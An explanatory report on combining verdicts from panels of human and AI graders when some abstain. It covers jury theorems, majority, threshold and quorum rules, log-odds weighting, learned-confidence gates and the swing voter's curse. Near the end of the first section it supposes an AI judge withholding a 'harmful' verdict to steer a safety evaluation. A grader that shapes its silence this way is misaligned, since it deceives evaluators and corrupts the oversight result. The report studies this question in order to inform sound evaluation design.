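# Combining verdicts from several graders of AI outputs when graders may abstain

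## Panels of graders and what happens when a verdict is missing

Developers and outside evaluators test an AI model by giving it prompts and judging its outputs. They can check some outputs mechanically, such as a sum or a program that comes with tests. Many others require judgment, for example to decide whether a reply gives real help with making a weapon or whether a contract summary leaves out an important clause. Evaluators give these outputs to a grader, which may be a person or a second AI model (an AI judge). The grader returns a verdict, such as "harmful" or "safe", or a score on a scale. Several graders who judge the same output form a panel, and a rule combines their verdicts into one result.

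Sometimes a grader returns nothing usable. The merged result then depends on who stayed silent, on why, and on how the rule counts silence.

### Why evaluators use panels

A single judge brings a single set of biases. *Vibe Coding on Trial* raises this problem for AI judges that vet database code and proposes a committee as the remedy. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, connects the use of committees to a 2024 paper by Verga and colleagues, who found that a panel of smaller, varied models did better than one large judge across six datasets.

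*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), by Microsoft researchers, tests how well AI systems read Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Domain experts break the reference answers into small claims, 5,414 of them for the 120 harder questions. Three AI judges (GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) each decide whether the system's answer states a given claim, and the majority verdict stands. Any two judges reached the full panel's verdict on 78 to 89 percent of claims, depending on the pair. They must have split on the rest, because two judges who agree already form a majority. If the third judge had abstained, the panel would therefore have tied on 11 to 22 percent of claims.

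In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) used a panel of three models to study why AI agents submit faulty engineering code after checking it themselves. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 each used the same codebook to label all 249 cases, and returned an uncertainty flag with the labels. The three sets of labels matched in 104 cases, and those labels were kept. The other 145 cases went to a fourth model, GPT-6 Astra, which was instructed not to decide by majority.

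### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that all graders have the same competence (probability of giving the correct verdict), that this is above one half, that one grader's mistake makes another's no more likely, and that every grader votes. Under these conditions, the majority verdict of an odd-sized panel becomes more likely to be correct as the panel grows, with a probability that approaches certainty. If competence is below one half, adding graders makes the majority less likely to be correct.

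The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares majority voting to tossing a coin biased towards the truth, because more tosses make it more likely that most are correct. The entry treats the assumption that votes are independent as the weak point. Graders who never speak to each other still share evidence, language and methods, which tends to make them wrong on the same cases.

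AI judges often make the same mistakes. Kohli asked nine judges from seven model families how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were logically related, and scored their answers against the majority of 100 human annotators. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. It would have been right about 94 percent of the time if the judges had erred independently at the same rates. All nine were wrong on 51 items. Kohli estimates that the panel had 2.18 effective votes, so it carried about as much information as two independent graders. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly reports that on 84 items that an automated decision model called Jev got confidently wrong, the median of three AI judges matched Jev's answer at least 82 times in each of three settings.

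Graders' competence is also less secure than it looks. A grader may be right about most outputs and still be wrong about most of those that someone has disguised well. The encyclopedia describes a tension between competence and independence. Independence is plausible only if we hold fixed the circumstances that the graders share, but some of those circumstances will be misleading, and competence then drops below one half.

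The assumption that everyone votes gets much less discussion. When some graders abstain, the panel shrinks, and a tie becomes possible if an even number remain. More importantly, the graders who still vote may differ from those who abstain. Average competence rises if the badly informed graders drop out and falls if the careful ones do. Telling which has happened requires knowing why the verdicts are missing, which the theorem doesn't cover.

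### Why a verdict goes missing

The simplest reason for a missing verdict is that the grader reads the output, cannot tell how to judge it, and answers "cannot assess" or skips it. A tie is a verdict, because the grader has looked at two answers and found them equally good. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in AI judges, uses one symbol in its tables for an AI judge's tie and another for a human's abstention. A grader that is unsure can still give a verdict, as in the engineering study, where judges could flag uncertainty and still give their labels.

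AI judges may also refuse to grade. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, so a judge asked to grade a reply about nerve agents may decline that too. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, allows for this in the documentation for its evaluation software, Inspect. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* gives three examples of why an output might go unscored: a refusal by the model, an external grader that returned no result, and an error.

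Technical failures are fairly common. A request may time out, or the judge may write its grade in a form that the software cannot read. An unreadable grade may mean that a sound verdict is lost. Kohli had 28 unreadable answers, under 0.1 percent of all judgments, and 21 of them came from one model, Llama 4 Maverick, so these failures may not be spread evenly across a panel. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* distinguishes unreadable answers by the grader from unreadable answers by the model under test, which matters because only the second kind reflects the tested model's behavior.

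A grader may also abstain because of a conflict of interest, as an employee of the company that built the model might. Evaluators could apply the same principle to an AI judge from the same developer, but many do not. In the Office benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro was both a judge and one of the systems under test, and the other two judges came from the developers of the other two systems. If the benchmark had excluded each judge from grading its own developer's answers, every panel would have had two members and no way to break a tie. Inspect goes further and has the model under test grade itself if the user names no grader.

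A verdict may be missing for two other reasons. A volunteer may sign up and never show up, which leaves a gap unrelated to any particular output. Or a grader may abstain strategically, withholding a clear opinion because of how it would affect the panel's result. The motive can be good, such as leaving the decision to better informed colleagues, or bad.

Here, "abstention" means a verdict that the grader chose to withhold, which excludes timeouts and unreadable grades. All of these can appear in the data as an empty cell, but they carry different information. If a server failed at random, the remaining verdicts are a fair sample of the panel. But if two judges refused because of alarming content, their refusals are some evidence that the output is harmful, and an evaluator who deletes them loses that evidence.

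### Rules for merging verdicts

Under the simplest rule, more than half of the verdicts cast must agree, and missing verdicts are not counted. Microsoft's *Grader*, the documentation of a panel tool for testing AI agents, describes this rule as the "majority" option. The tool discards judges that fail and computes the result from the rest, and the panel fails only if every judge does. If two judges on a panel of three fail, the third judge's verdict therefore counts as the majority.

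A fixed threshold over the whole panel counts every grader the evaluator asked, including those that return no verdict. Inspect now uses this rule. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, a grade wins only if more than half of the panel returns it, even when some graders give no readable grade. If no grade wins, Inspect leaves the output unscored and excludes it from the overall metrics. An earlier rule, which took the most common grade, is still available as an option.

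Under a single-flag rule, one "harmful" verdict is enough to mark the output as harmful. A unanimity rule requires every grader to agree, and its effect depends on which verdict they must agree on. If an output counts as safe only when all graders call it safe, any one of them can block it, so the rule amounts to a single-flag rule for harm. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) uses unanimity this way, accepting code only when every judge does. If an output instead counts as harmful only when all graders call it harmful, a single "safe" verdict clears it. Evaluators must also decide whether a missing verdict breaks unanimity.

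The mean (the ordinary average) and the median (the middle score) both suit scores on a scale. The median changes less when one grader's score is far from the rest. Either also works on yes-or-no verdicts if "harmful" counts as 1 and "safe" as 0.

A quorum is the minimum number of verdicts needed for a result to count. MLflow, an open-source toolkit for building and testing AI applications, in effect requires a verdict from every grader. If one grader returns no value, MLflow's built-in rules stop with an error. According to a comment in the code, this is so that a partial panel never "silently produces a misleading aggregate".

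Finally, a tie-break settles an even split, and methods vary considerably. Microsoft's tool uses the mean. Kohli used a fixed pseudo-random procedure. *Fortunate Recall* (2026), a study of memory in AI systems, had six models re-judge 100 verdicts and reported the one three-to-three split separately. MLflow picks the label that comes first alphabetically, so a tied output would be labeled "harmful" if the options were "harmful" and "safe", but "safe" if they were "unsafe" and "safe".

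### One panel under every rule

Suppose that five graders judge one output. Two return "harmful", one returns "safe", and two verdicts are missing.

| Rule | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of verdicts cast | 2 of 3 "harmful" | Harmful |
| Fixed threshold of three out of five | 2 of 5 "harmful" | Harm not confirmed |
| Single flag | 2 flags, 1 needed | Harmful |
| Unanimity needed for "safe" | 2 graders disagree | Not accepted as safe |
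| Unanimity needed for "harmful" | 1 grader disagrees | Harm not confirmed |
| Mean of verdicts cast | (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 | 0.67 |
| Mean over the panel, silence as "safe" | (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 | 0.40 |
| Median of verdicts cast | middle of 0, 1, 1 | 1, harmful |
| Quorum of four | 3 verdicts | No result |
| Tie-break | 2 against 1, no tie | Not needed |

The graders' opinions do not change from one row to the next. The "harmful" share is 67 percent of verdicts cast and 40 percent of the panel, and readers cannot interpret either figure unless the report states the denominator. If both missing graders had voted "harmful", the share would have been 80 percent, so the full panel's share could have been anywhere from 40 to 80 percent.

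"Harm not confirmed" does not mean "safe", either. Only one of the five graders called the output safe, which also falls short of a three-of-five threshold. Inspect would leave the output unscored, but an evaluator who counts only confirmed harms will in practice treat it as safe.

If one of the two graders who voted "harmful" also gives no verdict, the panel is tied one to one, even though its odd size was meant to prevent ties. With pass-or-fail scoring, Microsoft's tool would fall back on a mean of 0.5, which equals its default pass mark, so the output would pass. The single-flag rule would still mark it as harmful.

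### Choice, compulsion and silence

An evaluator can try to avoid missing verdicts by making participation compulsory, so that every grader must give a verdict, rather than voluntary, where graders may abstain. The engineering study was compulsory in effect. Hamdi and colleagues retried failed or invalid judgments, with up to three attempts per run, and kept one valid classification from each judge for each case. Kohli replaced each unreadable answer with a pseudo-random label, which fills the gap but adds no information. Besides the trouble of retrying, compulsory participation adds noise, because a grader with no idea of the answer contributes something close to a coin toss. Voluntary participation can lose useful verdicts, because some graders who doubt themselves are right more often than not.

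This leaves the empirical question of how far the scores of real evaluations move when verdicts are missing and the rule changes. It also leaves open whether panels are more accurate when graders must vote or when they may abstain, assuming that all of them aim for the right answer. Some graders may have other aims. Suppose that one of the two silent graders in the example judges the output harmful but withholds that verdict. Under the three-of-five threshold, the missing verdict would have been the third needed to find the output harmful, whereas under a majority of verdicts cast it would only have changed two against one to three against one. Can a grader in that position use silence to steer a safety evaluation, and has any grader done so?

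## The accuracy of a majority when graders abstain without strategy

When verdicts go missing at random, the panel shrinks and simple probability gives the cost. Suppose that n graders all have competence p and make their mistakes independently. The majority is correct with probability

A(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k graders are right.

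If each grader is independently right with probability p = 0.7, all three members of a panel are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. With five graders, this rises to 0.837. Two graders are both right with probability 0.49 and split with probability 0.42, so if a coin toss settles splits, their accuracy is 0.700, the same as one grader alone. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) show in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that, in general, an even panel with fair tie-breaking is exactly as accurate as the odd panel with one fewer member. The first missing verdict on a panel of five therefore lowers accuracy from 0.837 to 0.784, and the second doesn't lower it further. If each of the five verdicts independently has a 20 percent chance of going missing, the majority of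 verdicts cast is right with probability 0.796 on average.

If a verdict needs a majority of all graders, including those who abstain, abstentions can leave the panel without a result. *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (Böttcher and Kernell, 2021) gives a formula for this rule. It uses the probability that a member both votes and is right, which here is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The panel of five then reaches the correct result with probability 0.611, a wrong one with probability 0.093, and no result with probability 0.295. When it reaches a result, it is right 87 percent of the time, slightly better than the full panel, but coverage drops to about 70 percent.

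### Unequal graders and the best weights

Abstention can raise the majority's accuracy when graders differ in skill. Suppose one grader has competence 0.9 and two have 0.55. If all three vote, the majority is right when the strong grader and at least one weak grader are right (probability 0.718), or when the strong grader is wrong and both weak ones are right (0.030), for a total of 0.748. If both weak graders abstain, the strong one decides alone and accuracy rises to 0.9. If only one of them abstains and a coin toss settles ties, accuracy is 0.725, which is lower than when all three vote.

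An evaluator who knew each grader's competence could do better than count heads. Suppose that some graders call an output harmful and the rest call it safe. If the output is harmful, the probability of this pattern is the product of p for everyone who said "harmful" and of 1 − p for everyone who said "safe". If the output is safe, p and 1 − p change places. Assume that the two answers were equally likely beforehand, and that each grader is as good at recognizing harmful outputs as safe ones. The better guess is then the answer that makes the observed pattern more probable. Dividing one product by the other leaves a factor of p/(1 − p) for each "harmful" verdict and its inverse for each "safe" one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each grader's verdict should carry the weight

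w = ln(p/(1 − p)),

and the side with the larger total should win. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that, for independent graders, no other rule is more often correct. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, sets out the core of their proof and builds on it in a study of online organizations that decide by vote.

| Competence | Log-odds weight | Agreeing graders at 0.55 needed to outweigh one such grader |
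|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 23 |

A grader with accuracy 0.55 has a weight of 0.20. Ten such graders who agree have a total weight of 2.01, just below the 2.20 of a single grader with accuracy 0.9, so it takes eleven to outweigh that grader. Below an accuracy of 0.5 the weight is negative, because reversing the verdict of a grader who is usually wrong gives a verdict that is usually right.

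The assumption that both answers were equally likely matters in safety work, where harmful outputs may be rare. If only one output in ten is harmful, the evaluator should add ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20, to the "harmful" side. One "harmful" verdict from a grader with accuracy 0.9 then raises the odds of harm only to even.

Abstention is a crude form of this weighting. An ordinary majority gives every grader a weight of 1, and the option to abstain adds a weight of 0. In the panel of three, the correct weights are 2.20, 0.20 and 0.20. Each weak grader should have about an eleventh of the strong grader's weight, so 0 is much closer than 1 to the right value. Strnad proves that under the log-odds weights, adding an independent grader with competence of at least 0.5 never lowers accuracy. The weak graders therefore lower the panel's accuracy only because the majority rule gives them the same weight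 as the strong grader.

Abstaining in favor of a more accurate grader can lower overall accuracy. Twenty-one graders at 0.6 reach about 0.83 by majority, but if they all abstained in favor of a lone grader at 0.7, accuracy would fall to 0.70. Even seven graders at 0.6 do slightly better than the lone grader, at 0.71. Whether a weak grader should abstain therefore depends on the number and accuracy of the other graders as well as on its own accuracy. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that if errors are independent and only k models can take part, the k most accurate ones are the best choice, provided that the evaluator merges their answers optimally.

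### Learning one's own competence

Graders can abstain sensibly only if they have some idea of how competent they are. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) extends the jury theorem to voters that must estimate their own competence. Each grader has a fixed competence, which it estimates by working through T − 1 practice tasks and learning after each whether it was right. On the final task, it votes only if it is confident enough in its competence.

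A Beta distribution represents that estimate as a curve over competences from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, α and β. Each right answer adds one to α, and each wrong answer adds one to β. Under Beta(1, 1), every competence is equally likely. The grader's confidence is the share of the area under the curve above a critical competence, usually 0.5. The grader votes only if this share exceeds a threshold called the confidence gate.

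A grader who starts at Beta(1, 1) and gets three tasks right and two wrong ends at Beta(4, 3). The grader's confidence is the share of that distribution above 0.5. This equals the chance that six tosses of a fair coin give at most three heads, which is 42/64, or about 0.66 (Karge gives it as about 0.65). The grader votes if the threshold is 0.5 and abstains if it is 0.75. With four right and one wrong, confidence would be 57/64, or 0.89, and the grader would vote at either threshold.

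The first theorem gives a minimum for the probability that the majority is right. If q is the probability that a grader with competence p passes the gate, the minimum is

1 − exp( −[Σ (2p − 1)q]² / (2 Σ [(T − 1)(2p − 1)² + 4]) ),

with both sums running over all graders. The upper sum is the expected lead of correct votes over wrong ones. A grader below 0.5 reduces it, but by less if the gate usually keeps that grader out. A corollary uses the same exponential term as a ceiling on the probability that the panel accepts a false claim, which Karge terms collective hallucination.

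Another theorem recovers Condorcet's limit, in which accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. Besides independence, the theorem requires average competence to stay above 0.5 by a fixed margin. It also requires every grader with competence of at least 0.5 to have some minimum probability of passing the gate, so that the gate doesn't keep getting stricter as the panel grows.

Karge simulated the process 2,000 times per setting, with 20 rounds including the final vote. Half the graders had competence 0.35 and half 0.75, an average of 0.55. Gated panels did better than the same graders without a gate and better than a panel of identical graders at 0.55, because the gate raises the average competence of those who vote. With a threshold of 0.5 and a Beta(1, 1) start, a grader needs at least 10 right answers out of 19 to vote. About 99 percent of the better graders reach that, compared with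 9 percent of the worse ones, so the average competence of the voters rises to about 0.72.

Very strict gates made the majority less accurate. At a threshold of 0.99, a grader needs 15 right answers out of 19 to pass, and more than half of the graders with an accuracy of 0.75 fail.

The guaranteed minimum is far too low to be useful in practice. For 50 graders in this setting, the formula gives only about 0.17, whereas a normal approximation puts the true accuracy near 0.99. The minimum doesn't reach 0.95 until the panel has nearly 800 graders. Karge describes it as a worst-case bound and reports that the simulated results lie well above it.

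### When graders misjudge themselves

The results above depend on the less accurate graders being the ones who abstain. In the panel with one grader at 0.9 and two at 0.55, suppose the strong grader underestimates its own accuracy and abstains while the weak ones vote. The panel's accuracy is then 0.55, compared with 0.748 if everyone had to vote.

Karge tested a version of this problem by giving competent graders a pessimistic starting estimate and incompetent ones an optimistic one. The gated panel still beat the panel without a gate, because 19 rounds of feedback were enough to correct the starting estimates. With less feedback, the result can reverse. Suppose there are two practice tasks and the threshold is 0.5. Graders with accuracy 0.75 start from Beta(1, 1), so they vote only if they get both tasks right, which happens 56 percent of the time. Graders with accuracy 0.35 start from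 an overconfident Beta(4, 1) and always vote, even after two mistakes. With equal numbers of each, wrong votes outnumber correct ones on average, and a large enough panel is almost certain to be wrong.

This example meets both conditions of Karge's limit theorem, since average competence is 0.55 and every grader whose competence is at least 0.5 would vote at least a quarter of the time. The theorem therefore seems to need a further condition. Requiring all graders to share the same starting estimate and threshold is enough, because a better grader is then always at least as likely to vote as a worse one.

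Feedback is also scarce in the evaluations that most need graders. In Karge's model, every grader learns the correct answer to every practice task, and the final task comes from the same source as the practice tasks. An evaluator could build a practice set from outputs whose correct verdicts are known, but a grader's record on these may be a poor predictor of its accuracy on a new kind of harmful output.

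Karge's gate is also limited because it selects graders regardless of which output they are judging. Sasahara and colleagues compare two sets of questions for 14 independent advisers. If every adviser is right with probability 0.7 on every question, the majority is right with probability 0.938. If half the questions are easy (0.89) and half are hard (0.51), average competence is still 0.7, but the majority's accuracy falls to 0.765. It is almost always right on the easy half and right 53 percent of the time on the hard half. The gate would usually let all of these advisers vote on both halves. It would help much more if graders could recognize the hard questions and answer "cannot assess", though half the questions would then get no verdict.

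If evaluators know that the better graders are more likely to abstain, they can limit the loss of accuracy by taking a majority within each group of graders and then a majority of the group results. Böttcher and Kernell give an example with three groups. After abstentions, two groups with competence 0.9 have three voters each, while a third group with competence 0.1 has all five of its members voting. A single majority over all eleven voters is right with probability 0.68, but a majority of the three group results is right with probability 0.95, because the third group's higher turnout no longer gives it extra influence. If competence and abstention are the same in every group, the single majority works better.

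### Partial abstention

If graders each hold many votes, they can abstain partially by casting only some of them. Strnad proves that partial abstention can reproduce the log-odds weights exactly. Each grader casts votes in proportion to the log-odds weight for their competence, scaled so that no one has to cast more votes than they hold.

Suppose each member of the panel of three holds 1,000 votes. The grader at 0.9 casts all 1,000 of its votes. Each grader at 0.55 casts 91, because its weight of 0.20 is about 9.1 percent of the strong grader's 2.20. Eleven graders at 0.55 would cast 1,001 votes, just enough to outvote the strong grader. Full abstention rounds each weaker grader's 91 votes down to zero.

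The graders don't need to identify the strongest among them. They can agree in advance on a high maximum weight, such as 20, and each vote on a fraction of cases equal to their own weight divided by that maximum. A grader who deserved more than the maximum would be wrong at most about twice in a billion cases, so capping that grader's weight barely reduces the majority's accuracy.

The proof assumes that all voters want the correct answer, know their exact probability of being right, and err independently. Strnad calls these assumptions very strong and uses them as an easy test that a good voting method should at least pass. He notes that under the same assumptions, software could collect each voter's choice and stated competence and compute the best decision. An evaluator whose graders report their confidence reliably could do the same and would not need abstention. If the reports are unreliable,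 both partial abstention and weighting votes by reported confidence fail.

### Confidence after the vote

A panel's accuracy before it votes is an average over all the ways the vote could go. Once the verdicts are in, the probability that the majority is right depends on the actual split. If the graders are independent and each verdict has the same probability p of being correct, opposing verdicts cancel and only the margin m matters. The odds that the majority is right are then (p/(1 − p))^m, assuming that both answers were equally likely beforehand.

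Sasahara and colleagues consider 14 advisers who are each right with probability 0.7. Before the votes are seen, the probability that the majority is right is 0.938, but after an 8–6 split it is only 0.845. It is also 0.845 after a 2–0 vote, because it depends only on the margin, which is two in both cases.

The table shows what this means for a panel of five graders at 0.7 when silence is random.

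| Vote | Silent graders | Share of verdicts cast | Margin | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 | 100% | 5 | 0.986 |
| 4–1 | 0 | 80% | 3 | 0.927 |
| 3–0 | 2 | 100% | 3 | 0.927 |
| 2–0 | 3 | 100% | 2 | 0.845 |
| 3–2 | 0 | 60% | 1 | 0.700 |
| 2–1 | 2 | 67% | 1 | 0.700 |

The majority's share of the verdicts cast is a poor guide to confidence, because it can be 100 percent in votes that deserve quite different levels of confidence. Readers need the number of verdicts on each side to work out the margin.

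In the earlier example of two "harmful" verdicts, one "safe" and two missing, the output is 70 percent likely to be harmful if competence is 0.7, because the margin is one. The probability would have been 93 percent if both missing verdicts had been "harmful", and 30 percent if both had been "safe".

The calculation changes again if abstention depends on the output. Suppose that the two missing verdicts are refusals by AI judges, and that these judges refuse to grade 30 percent of harmful outputs and 10 percent of safe ones. Each refusal then triples the odds of harm. Each of the other three judges' decisions to grade lowers the odds slightly, because judges are more likely to grade safe outputs. Together, these effects raise the probability of harm from 70 to 91 percent, although the votes cast have not changed.

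### Shared errors and effective votes

All these results depend heavily on the graders being independent. If three graders each have an accuracy of 0.7, but two are copies of one model and always give the same verdict, the copies outvote the third whenever they disagree with it. The panel's accuracy is then 0.7 instead of the 0.784 that three independent graders would reach. Removing any one of the three, with a coin toss for ties, leaves accuracy at 0.7.

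The number of effective votes measures this kind of redundancy. Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two graders, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. However large the panel, the result cannot exceed 1/φ. With Kohli's measured correlation of 0.391, no number of similar judges could supply more than about 2.6. If four of the nine judges dropped out at random, the remaining five would still supply 1.95, against 2.18 for the full panel. Random silence is therefore cheap on a panel whose members mostly repeat one another, while the loss of a grader who makes different mistakes may be expensive.

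Better merging cannot remove errors that all graders share. Turkmen and colleagues model correlated errors through a hidden factor that affects every model's answer, and prove that the error rate has a floor even with infinitely many models and the best possible merging rule. For models with an accuracy of 0.7, the floor is about 12 percent if the correlation of the underlying factors is 0.2, and about 23 percent if it is 0.5. If the errors were independent, the floor would be zero. Their result about choosing the most accurate models also fails when errors are correlated, because a slightly weaker model that makes different errors can add more than another strong model that makes the same ones.

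But the number of effective votes doesn't determine how accurate a majority will be. Sasahara and colleagues describe three advisers who are all right half the time, split two to one in favor of the correct answer 30 percent of the time, and are all wrong 20 percent of the time. Each has competence 0.7, and the correlation between their errors is about 0.52, which gives roughly 1.5 effective votes. Yet their majority is right with probability 0.80, slightly above the 0.784 of three independent advisers, because the panel splits only when a single adviser is wrong, and the other two then outvote it.

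Shared errors also make a large margin weaker evidence that the majority is right. Two identical copies of a grader add two votes to the margin but only as much information as one. Kohli's nine judges were right on 90.9 percent of the items on which they all agreed. If their errors had been independent, their unanimous verdicts would almost certainly have been right.

The log-odds weights can fail badly when several graders rely on the same source. Suppose eleven graders with accuracy 0.55 all repeat one source, and a twelfth grader has accuracy 0.9. The eleven have slightly more combined weight than the twelfth, so they win every disagreement, and the panel's accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.55. Strnad gives a similar example and shows how partial abstention could fix the problem: each voter divides the weight of a piece of information by the number of voters who have it. The eleven graders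 would then have the combined influence of one vote. But each grader would have to know how many others rely on the same source, which is much harder to learn than its own track record.

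## Theory of voluntary and compulsory participation among graders who want the right answer

In the calculations so far, graders stay silent by accident or because they doubt their own competence, without considering what the rest of the panel is likely to do. Game theory models voters who do consider this, and looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no voter can do better by changing strategy alone. Most of this work concerns elections, but the reasoning carries over to panels that choose between "harmful" and "safe". Surprisingly, a voter who has an opinion, can vote without effort and wants the right result may still have reason to abstain, because voting can make that result less likely.

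### A panel with one expert

Suppose that 60 percent of outputs are safe and that three graders judge one of them. Grader A is always right, while B and C know only the 60 percent figure. The majority of verdicts cast wins, and a coin toss settles ties. All three graders want the panel to be right.

| B's choice | C's choice | Panel's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Abstain | 1.0 |
| Abstain | "Safe" | 0.8 |
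| Abstain | "Harmful" | 0.7 |
| "Safe" | "Harmful" | 1.0 |
| "Safe" | Abstain | 0.8 |
| "Safe" | "Safe" | 0.6 |

If B abstains, C's vote matters only when it differs from A's, because the panel then ties and the coin toss overturns A's verdict half the time. C's vote can therefore only lower the panel's accuracy. Always voting "safe" contradicts A on the 40 percent of outputs that are harmful and lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points, while always voting "harmful" contradicts A on the other 60 percent and lowers it by 30.

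If B always votes "safe", C does best by voting "harmful", even though C believes the output is probably safe. C's verdict matters only when A and B disagree, and they disagree only when the output is harmful. C's vote cancels B's and leaves the decision to A.

If participation is compulsory and B and C both vote "safe" because it is the more likely answer, they outvote A on every harmful output, and accuracy falls to 0.6. They could restore accuracy to 1.0 by agreeing that one will always vote "safe" and the other always "harmful". Without such an agreement, their best strategy is for each to vote "safe" at random 60 percent of the time, which gives an accuracy of 0.76.

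### The swing voter's curse

*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) gave this problem its name and standard model. The name alludes to the winner's curse in auctions. If several companies estimate the value of an oil lease and each bids its own estimate, the highest bidder has probably bid too much, because every rival estimated less. Sensible bidders therefore consider what must be true if their bid is the highest, just as sensible voters consider what must be true if their vote decides the election.

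The model has two candidates and two possible states of the world. Every voter knows the odds of each state. Partisans prefer one candidate whatever the state, while independents want the candidate who suits the state. Each voter learns the state with probability q and otherwise knows only the odds. The number of voters is random. Voting is free, the majority of votes cast wins, and a coin toss settles ties. Voters with the same preferences and information behave alike. Partisans always vote for their candidate and informed independents always vote for the right one, so only uninformed independents face a decision.

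Their calculation is easiest to follow in terms of graders. One more verdict can matter only if the others are tied, when it replaces a coin toss with a win, or if its side is one vote behind, when it replaces a loss with a coin toss. Either way, it raises that side's chance of winning by one half. Let h be the probability that the output is harmful. For a harmful output, let t be the probability that the other verdicts tie, r the probability that the right answer is one vote behind, and w the probability that the wrong answer is one vote behind. Let t′, r′ and w′ be the same probabilities for a safe output. Compared with abstaining, an uninformed grader changes the panel's accuracy by

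- ½[h(t + r) − (1 − h)(t′ + w′)] by voting "harmful", and
- ½[(1 − h)(t′ + r′) − h(t + w)] by voting "safe".

When we add the two expressions, the ties cancel and leave

½[h(r − w) + (1 − h)(r′ − w′)].

If the other uninformed graders abstain and there are no partisans, the informed graders keep the right answer ahead, so r is smaller than w and r′ is smaller than w′. The sum is then negative, so the two votes cannot both help, and a grader who is indifferent between them does harm with either. In the panel above, when B abstains, the wrong answer is always one vote behind, and the expressions give the losses of 0.3 and 0.2. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove the result for indifferent voters without assuming that the other uninformed voters abstain.

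Uninformed voters can have reason to abstain even when they strongly believe one option is better. In one of their examples, uninformed voters are 90 percent sure that the status quo is better than a proposed alternative, and there is at least one informed voter. If every uninformed voter backs the status quo, one of those votes can change the result only when someone has voted for the alternative. Only informed voters would do that, and only when the alternative is better, so the uninformed vote can only do harm. But if all uninformed voters switched to the alternative, each would want to switch back. If they all abstain, none of them has a reason to change.

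### Voting against the partisans

When some voters are partisans, uninformed independents can help by canceling out their votes. In a large electorate, if one candidate has more partisans, just enough uninformed independents vote for the other candidate to offset the difference, and the rest abstain. If there are too few independents to close the gap, all the uninformed ones vote for the candidate with fewer partisans. Their choice doesn't depend on the odds of each state, so they may vote for the candidate they think is probably worse.

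Feddersen and Pesendorfer illustrate this with an electorate in which 36 percent are partisans of one candidate, 28 percent are partisans of the other, and 36 percent are independents. A winning margin of 5 percent implies that about one independent in ten is informed. Of the roughly 32 percent of the electorate who are uninformed independents, 8 percentage points vote for the candidate with fewer partisans to offset the gap, and the other 24 abstain, although voting costs them nothing.

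As the electorate grows, the probability that it elects the candidate fully informed voters would have chosen approaches 1, even if only a small fraction of voters are informed. If uninformed voters instead voted for the candidate they expected to be better, they could outvote the informed voters, and that candidate would win in both states of the world.

An AI judge that calls nearly everything harmful has the same effect as a partisan, whatever the reason for its verdicts. In theory, an uninformed grader should answer "safe" to offset it. An evaluator who knows about such a judge can more simply remove it or give it no weight.

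### Graded expertise

Real graders seldom know everything or nothing, and *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013) accordingly lets expertise vary continuously. Each voter has a probability q, between 0.5 and 1, of favoring the better option. Voters know their own q and how expertise is distributed across the electorate. Beforehand, the two options are equally likely to be better. Voters err independently, all want the better option to win, and can vote for free. The number of voters follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts that simplifies the mathematics.

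Let P be the probability that one more vote for the better option would improve the result, and P′ the probability that one more vote for the worse option would spoil it. A voter with expertise q should vote if qP exceeds (1 − q)P′, or in other words if

q > P′/(P + P′).

The better option is more likely to be one vote ahead than one vote behind, so a vote for the worse option is more likely to affect the result than a vote for the better one. P′ is therefore larger than P, and the threshold is above 0.5. Voters who lean only slightly towards one option should abstain, even though they are more often right than wrong.

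In a large electorate, the ratio P′/P approaches the square root of the ratio of right votes to wrong votes. If T is the threshold and E is the average expertise of those who vote, this means that

T/(1 − T) = √(E/(1 − E)).

Taking logarithms connects the threshold to the best weights for graders of unequal expertise. The best weight for a grader at the threshold is half the log-odds weight for the average expertise E. Majority rule can give a grader only a full vote or none, so graders should vote if their best weight is closer to a typical participant's than to zero.

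If accuracy is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the threshold for voting is about 0.71, and 59 percent of a large electorate votes. Someone with an accuracy of 0.72 should vote, even though the electorate's average is 0.75 and thousands of voters may know far more. If a further group of infallible voters made up 20 percent of the electorate, the threshold would rise only to 0.75, and half of the fallible voters would still vote. The less accurate voters should take part because their votes matter only when the rest are almost evenly split, which happens when an unusual number of the better voters have made mistakes.

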